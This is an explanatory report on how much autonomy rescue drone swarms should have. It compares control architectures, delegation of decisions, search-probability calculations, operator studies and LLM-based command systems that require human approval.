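A central plan is usually most efficient when every drone can reach the dispatcher. If three drones fly behind a ridge and lose contact, they can finish their current cells, but the dispatcher cannot give them new ones. In a decentralised swarm they could keep dividing the ground among themselves, and in a hierarchy they could form a smaller group with its own leader. Zhu and colleagues cut all communication for 30 seconds in simulated groups of 65 robots. The groups re-formed in every trial and left at most three robots behind.

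The three architectures also differ in how fast they respond to new information. Suppose a phone signal places the walker in the north-east corner. A dispatcher can recalculate the plan and send twelve new assignments at once. In a decentralised swarm, the information passes from neighbour to neighbour. If the twelve drones form a chain and each relays once a second, it takes 11 seconds to reach the last one, and until then some drones follow the old priorities. That is a small delay in a half-hour search. Local control can be faster when a drone detects something. Zhou and Hunt (2026) point out in *Facultative Swarming* that drones near a casualty may need to act before a central planner finishes its next update.

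In large swarms, limited bandwidth is a reason to choose local messages over central control. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a survey of very small drones, reports that delays under central control grow in proportion to the number of drones and that a large swarm can saturate the radio channel. Local messages also use bandwidth. Horaira's drones send a list with an entry for every place in the pattern, so a similar list for the forest would have 100 entries, and each drone would receive a list from every neighbour. As Horaira's swarm and pattern grew together, the data each drone received grew faster than the number of drones.

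Leader drones can reduce the number of messages the operator receives by combining reports. In simulations by Kelly and colleagues, which had no human participants, the decentralised swarm sent the operator 9.9 messages a second, the hierarchy 4.5 and the mixed method 3.9. Even about four messages a second is far more than anyone could read, so software would have to filter them further.

Human oversight is the strongest argument for a dispatcher. *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) rates central control high for working with people, and decentralised and hybrid control low. The ratings are based on a reading of other studies, not on measurements. The paper concludes that central control with backups is better on every measure, but its table gives the alternatives higher marks for tolerating faults and robust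 communication.

Decentralised control may deserve a higher rating where drones use auctions, because the bids can explain why a drone chose its task. For example, drone 1 is going to B because drone 2's claim lapsed and drone 1 outbid drone 3 by 10 seconds. If the drones save the bids and send them with their claims, the operator can look up that explanation later. Flocking is much harder to explain, because a drone's position results from thousands of small adjustments to neighbours that have since moved.

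An order to stop the whole group should work even if the dispatcher or any one leader has failed. Every drone that receives the order can relay it, so it can travel beyond the ground station's range. A drone that receives nothing still needs a stored instruction, such as flying home after a minute without contact.

### Combining a central plan with local control

Zhou and Hunt propose using central planning when conditions allow and local coordination when they do not. In the forest, the dispatcher would assign cells to the drones it could reach, and drones cut off behind the ridge would hold auctions among themselves. A drone could switch to local control after 10 seconds without contact and return to central control only after 30 seconds of steady contact, so that a weak signal would not make it switch back and forth. When the groups reconnect, they have to merge their maps and resolve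 any duplicate claims, which takes more work the longer they have been apart.

Zhou and Hunt assume that the central planner always switches the drones to local control. It cannot switch a drone that has already flown behind the ridge, so each drone needs its own timer. Some drones will switch before others, and for a short time neither the central plan nor the auction will cover the whole group. Zhou and Hunt simulated switching only when transport tasks overloaded the planner, not when radio links failed.

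For twelve drones, this combination is still probably the best starting point. The central plan takes almost no computation and is the easiest to explain, and drones that lose contact can keep searching. The operator's map has to show which drones are following the central plan, which are coordinating locally, and how old each position is. Otherwise the operator may send a new order to three drones that cannot receive it, and tell the incident commander that they are on their way.

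## Deciding which decisions the swarm may take alone

The rescue service must decide which choices the swarm may make without human approval, whether a central computer or the drones themselves divide up the forest. A search involves at least eight kinds of decision. They differ in how urgent they are, what information the drones may lack, and whether a mistake can be undone.

| Decision | Time to decide | What the drones may not know | Cost of a mistake |
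|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a collision | Seconds | Very little that matters | A crashed drone, perhaps an injury |
| Choosing a route | Seconds to a minute | A rescue helicopter is on its way | Usually a longer flight |
| Dividing up the area | About a minute | A ground team is about to search one of the cells | Wasted flying time |
| Choosing where to search next | Minutes | A witness has just phoned the police | The walker waits longer, or the drones miss them |
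| Judging a sighting | Minutes | The walker borrowed a red jacket | Seconds for a false alarm, perhaps a life for a missed person |
| Approaching a person | Minutes | The person is confused and frightened | Possibly a fall |
| Ranking several victims | Minutes | One of them has internal injuries | Possibly a death |
| Ending the search | Hours | How long this walker could survive | A death, if the walker is still there |

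Two drones flying straight at each other, each at 5 metres per second, have 4 seconds to react from 40 metres apart. No operator could notice the danger, pick a drone and steer it away in that time, so the drones have to avoid collisions by themselves. They can also choose routes and divide up cells, because most mistakes there waste only a minute or two of flying. The service still has to tell them what they can't observe, for example by closing part of the airspace when a helicopter is due.

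Dismissing a real sighting does much more harm than raising a false alarm. The operator loses 15 seconds when the software flags a warm rock, but if it dismisses an image of the missing walker, the map will show that ground as searched and no drone may go back. It therefore makes sense to let the swarm flag any possible sighting and move doubtful images down the list, but not delete them.

A drone that has found someone can keep them in view from a distance without operator approval. It should need approval to fly down to them, because the noise could startle a confused person standing near a steep drop.

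### Setting autonomy for each part of a decision

Sheridan and Verplank's older scale of automation has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead sets a separate level for each of four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting on the decision.

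The forest swarm could use these settings:

| | Gathering | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a collision | Drones | Drones | Drones | Drones |
| Judging a sighting | Drones | Software sorts the images | Operator | Software updates the map |
| Choosing where to search next | Drones and people | Software compares plans | Operator, within the commander's plan | Drones |
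| Ranking several victims | Drones and ground teams | Software lists what the cameras show | Incident commander, with medical advice | Ground teams |
| Ending the search | Drones and people | Software estimates the chance that the walker is still there | Incident commander | Drones fly home |

The swarm can gather almost all the information and carry out most actions automatically, even when an operator makes the decision. For example, an operator who has approved a closer look at a warm shape has no reason to fly the drone there by hand.

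The four kinds of work are harder to separate in practice. In the earlier example with twenty-four drones, about 28 possible sightings were still unchecked when the drones finished. The software had put them at the bottom of the list, which in effect decided against them, even though its role was only to analyse the images and leave the decisions to the operator. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a similar criticism of the whole approach, that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The table is still useful for working out who needs to approve what, but predicting how a busy operator will behave takes a trial.

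It also doesn't settle how much a service loses by letting the swarm choose where to search, which is easier to answer with numbers.

### The cost of delegating strategy

Search planners work with two probabilities. Probability of area is the chance that the missing person is in a particular area. Probability of detection is the chance that a search of that area would find them if they were there. Together they give the probability of success:

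probability of success = probability of area × probability of detection

If the search covers several areas, their probabilities of success add up.

*Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to estimate probability of area. The software calculates how long the missing person would need to walk to each cell of the map, given the slopes, the water and the person's fitness. Cells the person is unlikely to have reached yet get a low weight. The software multiplies this weight by a second one, based on how strongly that type of person is drawn to trails, buildings, shorelines and other features. If a search of an area finds nothing, the probability there goes down.

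Probability of detection depends on coverage, which is the area the cameras sweep divided by the area of the ground. The forest example assumes that

probability of detection = 1 − exp(−coverage)

Under this assumption, sweeping an area once finds a person there 63% of the time, and sweeping twice finds them 86% of the time. The curve suits a search where strips overlap unevenly and branches hide some of the ground. A real service would need to measure detection rates in similar forest.

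Now divide the forest into a western and an eastern half, each of 2 square kilometres. In 28 minutes the twelve drones can sweep 4 square kilometres, so the two halves share a total coverage of 2. Suppose the probability map gives the west 70% and the east 30%. The best split is the one at which a little more coverage would help equally in either half, because otherwise it would pay to move some drones across:

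0.7 × exp(−west) = 0.3 × exp(−east), where west + east = 2

west = 1 + ½ × ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 1.42, and east = 0.58

probability of success = 0.7 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.44 = 66%

An even split would succeed 63% of the time, so the map adds only 3 percentage points.

Then a witness tells the police that someone matching the walker's description took the eastern path, which changes the probabilities to 20% west and 80% east. If nobody passes this on to the swarm, it keeps its old split and the chance of success is about 50%, which is worse than if it had ignored the map and searched evenly. If the swarm is told and replans, it puts a coverage of 0.31 in the west and 1.69 in the east, and the chance of success is about 71%.

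An operator can also make the plan worse. Suppose there was no witness and the original map was right, but the operator moved the drones east on a hunch that walkers always head for the eastern viewpoint. The chance of success would drop from 66% to 43%.

| Coverage, west / east | If the map is right (70/30) | If the clue is right (20/80) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.42 / 0.58, following the map | 66% | 50% |
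| 0.31 / 1.69, following the clue | 43% | 71% |
| 0.90 / 1.10, giving each an even chance | 62% | 65% |

Switching completely is better than staying put only if the clue is right more than about 53% of the time. An unsure operator does better to enter the clue with an honest estimate of its reliability. If the map and the clue are equally likely to be right, the combined probabilities are 45% and 55%, and the resulting split has at least a 62% chance of success either way. This suggests that people should supply evidence and say how far they trust it, while software works out where to send the drones.

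Waiting for approval reduces the chance of success much less than lacking the information does. Suppose the clue arrives as the drones set off, and they follow the old split for 4 minutes while the operator considers the new one. They still have time to reach the best totals, so the final chance of success remains 71%. Even a 14-minute wait lowers it only to 68%.

More seriously, the walker waits longer. Drones that switched immediately would have a 51% chance of finding the walker within 14 minutes. With a 4-minute wait for approval, the chance is 48%, and if they still haven't switched by the 14-minute mark, it is 30%. These figures assume that the drones search both halves at once under the old plan and concentrate on the east after switching. They exclude the time taken to fly across.

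### Do people improve the search?

Few good experiments have tested whether real operators help more often than they harm. Researchers at the University of Southampton built the Human And Robot Interactive Swarm simulator, HARIS, partly to compare supervised swarms with fully autonomous ones. *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a search in which five simulated drones visit twelve possible casualties. The autonomous swarm has to fly all the way to each one to find out whether it is real. A person can watch the camera image sharpen as a drone approaches and classify the target early, so the drone can skip the rest of the flight.

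The score is the number of classifications per minute multiplied by their accuracy. Hunt and colleagues expected people to beat the autonomous swarm, but they published no scores for either, so their work doesn't show that people do better, despite its title. The score would also be a poor guide for a rescue service, because three classifications a minute at 60% accuracy score 1.8, the same as two a minute at 90%, and a missed casualty counts the same as a false alarm.

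*The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues, 2023) reports results from HARIS, but every swarm in the study had a human operator. The study asked 120 people online to direct a swarm and decide whether blurry aerial images showed casualties. Half could send a spare drone to fetch a sharper image. This group trusted the swarm more and reported a higher workload, but did not identify significantly more casualties correctly. On average, people classified 11.5 of the 20 targets in 16 minutes. Only 7 of the 120 had ever operated a drone, so trained crews might have made better use of the sharper images.

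The best direct comparison of robot teams with and without an operator comes from ground robots. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022), teams of three or four robots searched an outdoor course for hidden objects such as ropes, helmets and a dummy survivor, in twelve half-hour missions. The robots found 90 of 96 objects with an operator directing them and 81 of 96 without one. The operators mostly set priorities and left the robots to carry them out. In one pair of missions, the autonomous robots got stuck at a narrow gap that the operator's team passed.

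The operators rated their mental demand and effort significantly higher when they directed the robots. They also took longer to check the images the robots sent back, averaging 1 minute 43 seconds compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they had no robots to direct. Part of that difference may be because they had already seen the objects by the second review. Each operator directed the robots first and then reviewed the autonomous team's finds on the same course, with the objects in the same places.

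Robinson and colleagues tested only two operators, each with about 100 hours of experience on the system. Their result is good evidence that skilled people can improve where robots search. Because a person checked the detections in both conditions, it is no evidence that robots can judge sightings alone.

Less experienced people may do better if they let the swarm act on its own. In *Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, by Popović, Schlafly and colleagues, 16 people collected treasure in a virtual city while pursuers chased them and three drones watched for other people. Experienced video-game players did slightly better when the drones combined the player's priorities with their own. Novices did best when the drones were fully autonomous. Someone running through streets has less attention to spare than an operator at a desk, but perhaps not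 much less than one with three radio calls to answer.

Whether human control helps also depends on the terrain. In an experiment with robots that searched for and collected targets, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013), in *Human Swarm Interaction*, found that simple autonomous swarms outperformed human operators in open environments, while operators adapted better to complex ones with obstacles. Together, these studies support letting a trained operator redirect the search when there is a reason to, but offer little evidence for making the swarm wait for instructions on every move.

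### Letting the swarm change strategy within limits

The most developed proposal for giving a rescue swarm some control of its strategy is CAIRN, described in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025). CAIRN is designed to choose among five search strategies, which focus on trails, waterways, shelters, the contours of the land or the region around the missing person's last known position. A statistical model gives each strategy a probability based on the terrain, the weather and what is known about the person. When a drone spots an unfamiliar object, language models describe it, assess its relevance and suggest what to do next.

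The drones' freedom to change strategy depends on how evenly the probabilities are spread across the strategies. In one example, region search has 65% and waterways, the next most likely, has 12%. A drone may continue region search or switch to it without asking, but any other change of strategy needs a person's approval. In another example, four strategies have between 21% and 23% each and the fifth has 12%. Drones may switch among those four if they notify the operator.

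The forest calculation supports giving the swarm more freedom when it is less certain. If the original map had been 50/50, the loss from missing the witness's clue would have been 7 percentage points instead of 20. When the options look about equally good, picking the wrong one does less harm.

A more serious weakness of the rule is that a drone needs approval to leave the favoured strategy but not to continue with it. In the forest, the rule would allow a swarm that didn't have the witness's clue to keep searching the west, with a 50% chance of success. The operator would see no request, because the swarm's information would not have changed. One remedy would be to make the operator reconfirm the strategy at intervals, or whenever the police log a new report.

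CAIRN also lets a drone take a two-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree, but queues longer detours for a person or the central planner to consider. Three further language-model agents check each plan for safety, ethical and legal problems, and pass it to the operator if their assessments conflict. Separate software enforces fixed limits on altitude, range, battery reserve and no-fly zones, whatever the rest of the system recommends.

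Cleland-Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated search by seven drones for a girl lost in the Rocky Mountains. The drones began with region search and found a doll, which the software classified as relevant, and a pair of spectacles, which it classified as irrelevant. A red object in a tree turned out to be nothing. Then a drone spotted a red hat in the lake, which raised the probability of waterways search, but not enough for the swarm to switch by itself. The operator approved the change, and a drone found the girl on the shore.

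The success therefore depended on the operator, because the software shifts its strategy weights slowly, even after a strong clue. A highly relevant clue, identified with high confidence, multiplies the weight of the strategy it supports by 1.8, and the software then rescales all five weights to add up to 100%. In the example, where region search starts at 65% and waterways at 12%, the hat would raise waterways to only 20% and leave region search at 59%. Waterways would overtake region search only after three such clues, whereas most people looking for a small girl would send a drone to the lake after one.

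The simulation is more a demonstration than a test. The researchers placed the relevant clues along routes the missing person might plausibly have taken, and they used their own judgement to set many of the probabilities. They left a comparison with an ordinary grid search for later work. Each language-model step took 30 to 45 seconds, so the five reasoning steps took about two and a half to four minutes, no faster than a reasonably attentive operator. Language models could also give inconsistent answers. When asked twice whether a damaged blue bicycle was relevant to a search for a cyclist on a red one, the model answered yes once and no once.

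In follow-up work, Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues added an independent check on the language model's plans. The check compares the plan's search area with every other area on the probability map. It approves the plan if the area ranks high enough and its probability is close enough to the best available, sends borderline plans to a person, and rejects the rest. The language-model part was also much quicker, averaging 12 seconds per clue, though the check took up to a minute on average in the largest region.

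The researchers ran 350 tests based on ten fictional or partly fictional searches. In the table, the map does not yet account for the new clue.

| Where the clue was | Approved | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the expected search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Far from the last known position | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The check was clearly more likely to send a plan to a person when the clue was distant. The tests did not measure whether the approved plans would have led to the missing person, so we can't tell from the percentages whether this extra caution was right. Oversight could be a lot of work, since more than two in five plans went to a person even when the clue was in a likely place.

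More plans passed the check once the map took account of the clue. This reduces the operator's work but makes the check less independent, because the language model decides which clues are relevant. A clue it judges relevant raises the probabilities around it, which helps the model's own plan pass. If the model mistook a stranger's glove for the walker's, a plan to search the wrong place would be more likely to pass. In the tests it accepted none of the ten irrelevant clues, which is encouraging, but ten clues are too few to rule the problem out. It overlooked 3 of 50 relevant ones, including smoke from a campfire.

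### Who is responsible for the swarm's choices

In a conventional search or fire response, it is fairly clear that the drones follow the commander's plan. Bjurling, Granlund and colleagues (2020), in *Drone Swarms in Forest Firefighting*, asked eight Swedish firefighters and unit commanders how they use a drone at a forest fire. The operator surveys the area and helps the commander judge how the fire will spread, and the commander then makes the plan. A swarm that chooses its own strategy takes over part of the commander's job, so approval from just any human isn't enough. The operator can reasonably approve moves within the commander's plan, such as searching the stream before the ridge. The commander should approve moving most of the drones to the other half of the forest, because that changes the plan itself and ground teams may already be there.

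One objection to delegating strategy is that it leaves people responsible for choices they didn't make. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*, a 2014 paper, warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a problem, especially when society still holds them responsible for the outcome. The operator in the forest might have had seconds to notice a bad decision among dozens of good ones. This leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap, because blaming the operator seems unfair, blaming software makes little sense, and the software's designers may not have foreseen the situation.

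Defenders of delegation can reply that commanders have always been responsible for choices they didn't make. When a ground team's leader decides which side of a gully to search, the commander is still responsible for having sent that leader there. On this view, a commander who knows what a swarm can do and sets sensible limits is responsible for its strategy in the same way.

Delegating to a swarm differs from delegating to a human team leader, who can object to a poor order, explain a decision afterwards and take some of the blame. The commander also has far less experience of how swarms go wrong than of how people do. Delegation is therefore easier to defend when the swarm's limits are narrow and its behaviour is familiar from training.

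It also helps to ask who could have prevented a particular mistake. Suppose the drones never went east because the witness's report didn't reach them. An operator who had the report but forgot to enter it bears some responsibility, though less if the service had given them more work than one person could do. If the software had no way to enter a witness report, the people who designed or bought it are at fault. If the police never passed the report on, neither the operator nor the swarm could have used it.

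Answering these questions afterwards requires a record. The prototype by Merritt and colleagues stores a summary of what the drones did after each command. A record used to judge responsibility would also have to include what the operator could see at the time and how long they had to respond.

### Ranking victims

Software could rank victims quickly and consistently, using rules that doctors had agreed in advance, and it wouldn't favour whoever shouted loudest. A tired commander might do worse. But a drone's camera can't measure blood pressure or see internal bleeding, and a person lying still under a tree could be asleep, dead or in urgent need of help. The software could therefore rank victims wrongly even if the doctors' rules were sound.

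The rule itself also involves a moral choice, which can arise before anyone has been found. Suppose two walkers are missing, one in each half of the forest, and thick canopy in the east makes each sweep there half as effective. The drones still have a total coverage of 2 to share.

| Aim | Chance of finding the western walker | Chance of finding the eastern walker | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
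| Find as many people as possible | 68% | 35% | 1.03 |
| Give both the same chance | 49% | 49% | 0.97 |

The first plan finds slightly more people on average, but the eastern walker is about half as likely to be found as the western one, purely because of where each got lost. Reasonable people could prefer either plan. A planner that only maximises the probability of success selects the first, and the commander may not realise that there was a choice.

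If the commander sets the aim before take-off, software can divide up the search area alone, because the options are easy to describe in advance. Once drones have found several injured people, the commander has to weigh their condition against how soon a team can reach each of them, and the details will rarely match instructions written before the flight. Software can still show the images, positions and travel times, and suggest an order that the commander can change.

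### When waiting does harm

The strongest moral argument for delegating decisions to the swarm is that people can die while it waits for an operator's approval. Keeping to the old plan is also a decision, and having a human make it does not help a walker exposed to the cold.

For strategy, the forest figures weaken this argument but don't refute it. A 4-minute wait lowered the chance of finding the walker within 14 minutes from 51% to 48%, a small loss if the wait lets someone catch a bad change of plan. But an overloaded operator might take much longer than 4 minutes to answer, or never notice the request.

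If nobody answered a request to move to a new area within a time limit of 4 minutes, the swarm could send half its drones there and keep the others where they were. The operator could still call them back, and a mistaken move would waste only some flying time. Services would need to set the limit after finding out how long their own operators take to understand and answer a request.

The same rule would be dangerous for decisions that are hard to reverse. If the operator doesn't answer a request to fly down to a frightened person, the drone should stay where it is. And no swarm should end a search because nobody objected. Suppose the commander was 90% sure that the walker was in the forest, and the drones have completed their first plan, which had a 66% chance of success, without finding anyone. The chance that the walker is there is still 75%.

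## Choosing how the operator gives commands

Methods of commanding a swarm differ in how much the operator has to work out. For example, an operator might want four drones to search a stream again because the first images were too dark to show a person. The operator could send each drone to a series of points, mark the stream as a place of interest, or steer one drone along it with the others following. They could also order a ready-made area search or type "check the stream again, the pictures were too dark".

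| Method | The operator specifies | The swarm fills in | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting drones and setting waypoints | Which drones go, and where | The flight between points | The wrong drone goes, or the operator runs out of time |
| Placing beacons | A place, a range and a behaviour | Which drones respond | No drone comes near, or too many do |
| Steering a leader or helper | The movements of one aircraft | How the others react | The group splits, or follows a mistake |
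| Ordering a tactic | A named behaviour and an area | Which drones go, their routes and spacing | No tactic fits the situation |
| Speaking or typing a goal | The result they want | Tasks, places, drones and routes | The software misreads the goal |

### Selecting drones or placing beacons

The operator can select drones by drawing a box around them on the screen, then give them an order that they keep wherever they fly. A beacon marks a circle on the map, and any drone that enters it adopts the beacon's behaviour. The ground station can broadcast a beacon across an area, so only selection needs up-to-date positions for the drones.

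Kolling and colleagues compared selection and beacons with 32 people, mostly students, who each used one method to direct 50 to 200 simulated robots. In five-minute missions, the robots had to gather information from people who appeared at random places. Both groups could order the same seven behaviours, such as stopping, moving to a point or spreading out. With 100 robots, participants using selection scored 779 points on average, 24% more than the 627 scored by those using beacons.

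Operators who used beacons gave fewer instructions per mission (39, compared with 56), but each instruction changed the behaviour of about 30 robots instead of 10. The more robots their beacons affected, the worse they tended to score. A badly placed beacon also kept doing harm until the operator removed it.

The advantage of selection may not hold for twelve drones. With 50 robots, people using beacons collected 39% of the available information and people using selection collected 37%. Selection was ahead only with 100 robots or more. The best automatic programs beat both groups on every map, so operators in complex terrain outperformed only the simpler programs. But the programs were written for this one task, and a real search is less predictable.

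Rescue professionals had more trouble with selection. In *User Interface Design for UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue* (Bahodi, Hoang and Buchholdt, 2022), two senior sergeants from the Danish Emergency Management Agency tried selection, beacons and a leader drone on a tablet, with two real drones overhead. While trying to select the second drone, one sergeant accidentally sent the first towards it, and on the screen they seemed about to collide. The sergeants found beacons easiest, but more useful for planning than during a search. They also wanted beacons in any shape, such as the outline of a forest that the drones should fly around without entering.

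The researchers imitated the beacon and leader functions by flying the drones by hand, so the trial is better evidence of what experienced crews want than of how well each method works.

### Steering a leader or a helper

The operator directs one leader drone in the swarm, and the others follow it, for example by flocking. If the leader flies into the wrong valley, its followers do too. The sergeants preferred this method because they had to direct only one drone, although they couldn't easily tell from the screen which drones were following it.

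An operator can direct a swarm through a robot helper, which stays outside the swarm and influences it as a sheepdog influences sheep. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026) tested two ways of controlling the helper. In virtual reality, 24 people, mainly from a university, herded 25 simulated swarm members into a pen in scored trials of 90 seconds each. In one version they steered the helper continuously with a joystick. In the other they pressed buttons for ready-made movements: circle left, circle right, drive the swarm forward, or stop.

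The software kept recalculating the outline of the flock so that the helper would not run into it and scatter it. For the drive command, it aimed for a point behind the flock:

helper's target = centre of flock − (radius of flock + safety margin) × direction to the pen

Members of the flock moved away from the helper and so towards the pen.

On average, people penned 20 of the 25 with ready-made movements and 10 with the joystick. They rated their workload at 9.66 with the ready-made movements and 11.87 with the joystick, on the 21-point scale of the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Both effects were very large, with a partial eta squared of 0.77 for the score and 0.59 for workload. This measure is the share of the variation associated with the choice of control, after setting aside other conditions and lasting differences between people. The workload effect is large even though the average fell by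 only 19%, because people's ratings moved fairly consistently in the same direction.

Ten of the 24 still preferred the joystick, and 14 suggested combining the two. One likely reason is that the buttons offered no good way to handle a split flock, because a single helper can't drive two groups at once. Flocks split when their members were only loosely attracted to each other.

A rescue swarm rarely needs a sheepdog-like helper to herd it, because its drones can receive orders directly. The experiment is more relevant as a comparison of button and joystick control. The buttons helped because the software determined where the helper should be, while people using the joystick had to work this out themselves as the flock moved.

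### Ordering a tactic

A tactic applies the same idea to the whole swarm. The operator chooses "search area" and draws a line around the stream, and the software picks the drones, divides the ground and sets the spacing.

This is close to what the Danish sergeants asked for. They wanted to set up a mission in a few steps, let the system suggest the search paths, and change them if necessary. They didn't mind which drone did a job unless that drone had found something. Bahodi and colleagues had expected the sergeants to want as much control as possible.

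Operators may avoid a tactic if they can't predict its result. In a study by Kolling and colleagues, participants could order robots to agree on a meeting place, which was usually near where most of the robots already were. Participants mostly gathered the robots by sending them to a point instead.

Tactics also leave out the reason for an order. If four drones search the stream again at the same height with the same camera, they'll probably bring back the same dark pictures. The operator can prevent this by changing the height or camera, if the tactic has those settings and the operator remembers them. A typed sentence can include the reason, and software may be able to work out that the drones should fly lower or use thermal cameras.

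### From a sentence to a flight

The prototype that Merritt and colleagues built can take such a sentence. It serves NAMUR, a Danish project on drones for rescue and firefighting, and divides the work among five language-model agents, each with a narrow job. The order about the stream would go through these steps:

1. **Interpret the goal.** The Coordinator Agent works out what the operator wants. It can look up earlier commands, which helps it to understand "again".
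2. **Split it into tasks.** The Coordinator asks the Spatial Agent to find the stream and the Swarm Agent to arrange the flights.
3. **Call fixed tools.** The Spatial Agent uses a digital map with the live positions of drones and responders, and ordinary software calculates the distances. Another tool can plan routes that cover the area.
4. **Show a preview.** The Swarm Agent chooses available drones, and the operator sees the proposed actions.
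5. **Get approval.** Nothing flies until the operator confirms.
6. **Execute.** The Swarm Agent sends the coordinates and drone numbers to the flight software. The Summarizer Agent then reports what happened and stores the report for later commands.

The Events Agent handles orders with a time attached, such as bringing every drone home at 18:00. Merritt and colleagues have demonstrated the prototype with real ground robots and drones but do not report whether it helps operators.

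*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason for using fixed tools. In an early version of the system, the language model wrote its own code for dividing up the routes. One model changed the scale of the map coordinates without warning, which shifted every route. The team then moved route planning into a fixed tool that works the same way whichever model calls it.

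The finished system received a one-sentence request, such as "check whether one of the houses is on fire", and used an old aerial map to choose which places to inspect. It located the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions. In five of the eleven failures, the model had placed no waypoint near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the image-checking software missed it.

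The first five failures show that a goal delegates much more than a tactic does. An operator who orders an area search decides which ground the drones will cover, but one who types a goal may leave that choice to the model. This made the searches faster, with five drones taking 363 seconds on average, about half the time they would have needed to photograph the whole map. But a missing walker may be nowhere near a building or other obvious landmark, so it would be safer to let the model interpret the request and leave the choice of ground to the probability map and the operator.

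An operator who types a one-sentence command still has to check the images that come back. A typical mission returned 37 images, and in a typical wildfire mission only 57% of the images showed the fire.

### What changes when people check the plan

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on human approval. Its system, LLM-CRF, turns speech and marks on a map into a plan. The operator sees a summary, the model's reasoning and the code that will control the drones, then approves the plan or asks for changes.

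Ten drone operators, from novices to experts, each used four methods in ten simulated disasters, for a total of 400 trials. One drone mapped obstacles, another looked for survivors with a thermal camera and a third relayed radio signals. A mission failed if a drone crashed, lost its link or entered a zone of strong wind.

In the manual method, the operators wrote and debugged the control program in Python. The "plain model" was the same language model without the rescue knowledge and worked examples that LLM-CRF supplies. The version without feedback carried out its first plan immediately.

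| | Manual coding | Plain model | LLM-CRF without feedback | LLM-CRF with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful missions | 87% | 11% | 62% | 94% |
| Search coverage | 94.8% | 71.3% | 92.3% | 96.2% |
| Survivors found | 93.1% | 68.5% | 79.8% | 94.8% |
| Average mission time | 1,295 s | 393 s | 387 s | 463 s |
| NASA-TLX workload, out of 100 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 42.8 | 28.3 |

With feedback, missions took 64.2% less time than with manual coding. Workload fell by 42.9 points, which is a 60% reduction, although Ji and colleagues report it as 42.9%. Both results overstate the system's practical benefit, because rescue crews don't write Python during a search. A fairer test would compare the system with drawing a search area on a map. The gains in coverage and survivors found were under two percentage points. The plain model's poor result is weak evidence about today's models, since Qwen-14B-Chat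 was a small model from 2023.

Comparing the two versions of LLM-CRF is more useful, because they differ only in whether a person checked the plan. Without feedback, 38% of missions failed: 19% because of wind, 12% because the relay drone was badly placed and 7% because of faulty routes among obstacles. When operators flagged a problem, for example by telling the system to avoid the north-west, it replanned successfully 97% of the time. The wind zones appeared at least a minute into the mission, so some of the benefit probably came from being able to step in later rather than from approving the first plan.

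It is unclear whether checking plans raised or lowered workload. Ji and colleagues write that feedback raised the score from 28.3 to 42.8, which would make the work about 50% more demanding, but their results table gives a lower score with feedback than without it. If the table is right, people found correcting a plan less demanding than watching an unchecked one fail.

### Commands in a long mission

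A plan that was right at take-off can become wrong as new tasks arrive. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, combined a language model with rules in temporal logic, a formal notation for the order in which things may happen. In the forest, one rule might be:

(not descend) until approved

Software turns the rules into a chart of every permitted order of tasks. The language model then works out the steps for each task, and a separate program assigns them to robots. The rules can guarantee the order of events, but not that the model interprets the scene correctly. The rule above would keep a drone from descending too early, but it wouldn't prevent the model from confusing a person with a log.

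In a simulated emergency at a chemical plant, one operator supervised 40 flying and ground robots for 11 minutes. The system handled 41 tasks without breaking an ordering rule and took about 30 seconds on average to respond to a new one. In a harder comparison, it completed 96% of tasks, while the best of the other methods completed 76%. Here too, performance dropped without human checks. When Chen and colleagues removed them, the number of completed tasks fell from 98 to 57.

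In a questionnaire, eighteen volunteers, three with relevant expertise, rated their workload 49% lower with the system than when they planned by hand. The paper's abstract describes this as a reduction in physiological stress, but the bodily measures fell by only about 11%. The operator of the 40 robots made 140 inputs in 11 minutes, or about one every five seconds. That may be far fewer than manual planning would need, but it leaves little time to check sightings or talk to the incident commander.

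A single order can also go out of date. If the operator types "keep two drones above the ground team" and the software converts this once into map coordinates, the drones will stay at those coordinates when the team moves on. *UAVGENT* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by storing the order relative to the moving target. A language model checks at regular intervals whether the flight still matches the order, and corrects it if not. Between checks, each drone keeps its place using only the positions of its neighbours.

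Zhang and colleagues prove that the drones' formation errors stay within a limit between checks, as long as wind and other disturbances are limited and the same drones stay in range of each other. The proof concerns how closely the drones follow the model's instructions, so it would still hold if the model had misunderstood the operator. Automatic corrections can also bypass the preview. A rescue service could allow corrections that keep the drones above the ground team and require approval for any that send them somewhere new.

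### Giving the swarm time to settle

Frequent corrections can make a swarm perform worse, even when each one is sensible. The drones need time to agree on what to do after a command, so the swarm may improve for a while if the operator leaves it alone. Researchers call this neglect benevolence. The fan-out estimate, by contrast, assumes that a drone's performance declines while the operator neglects it.

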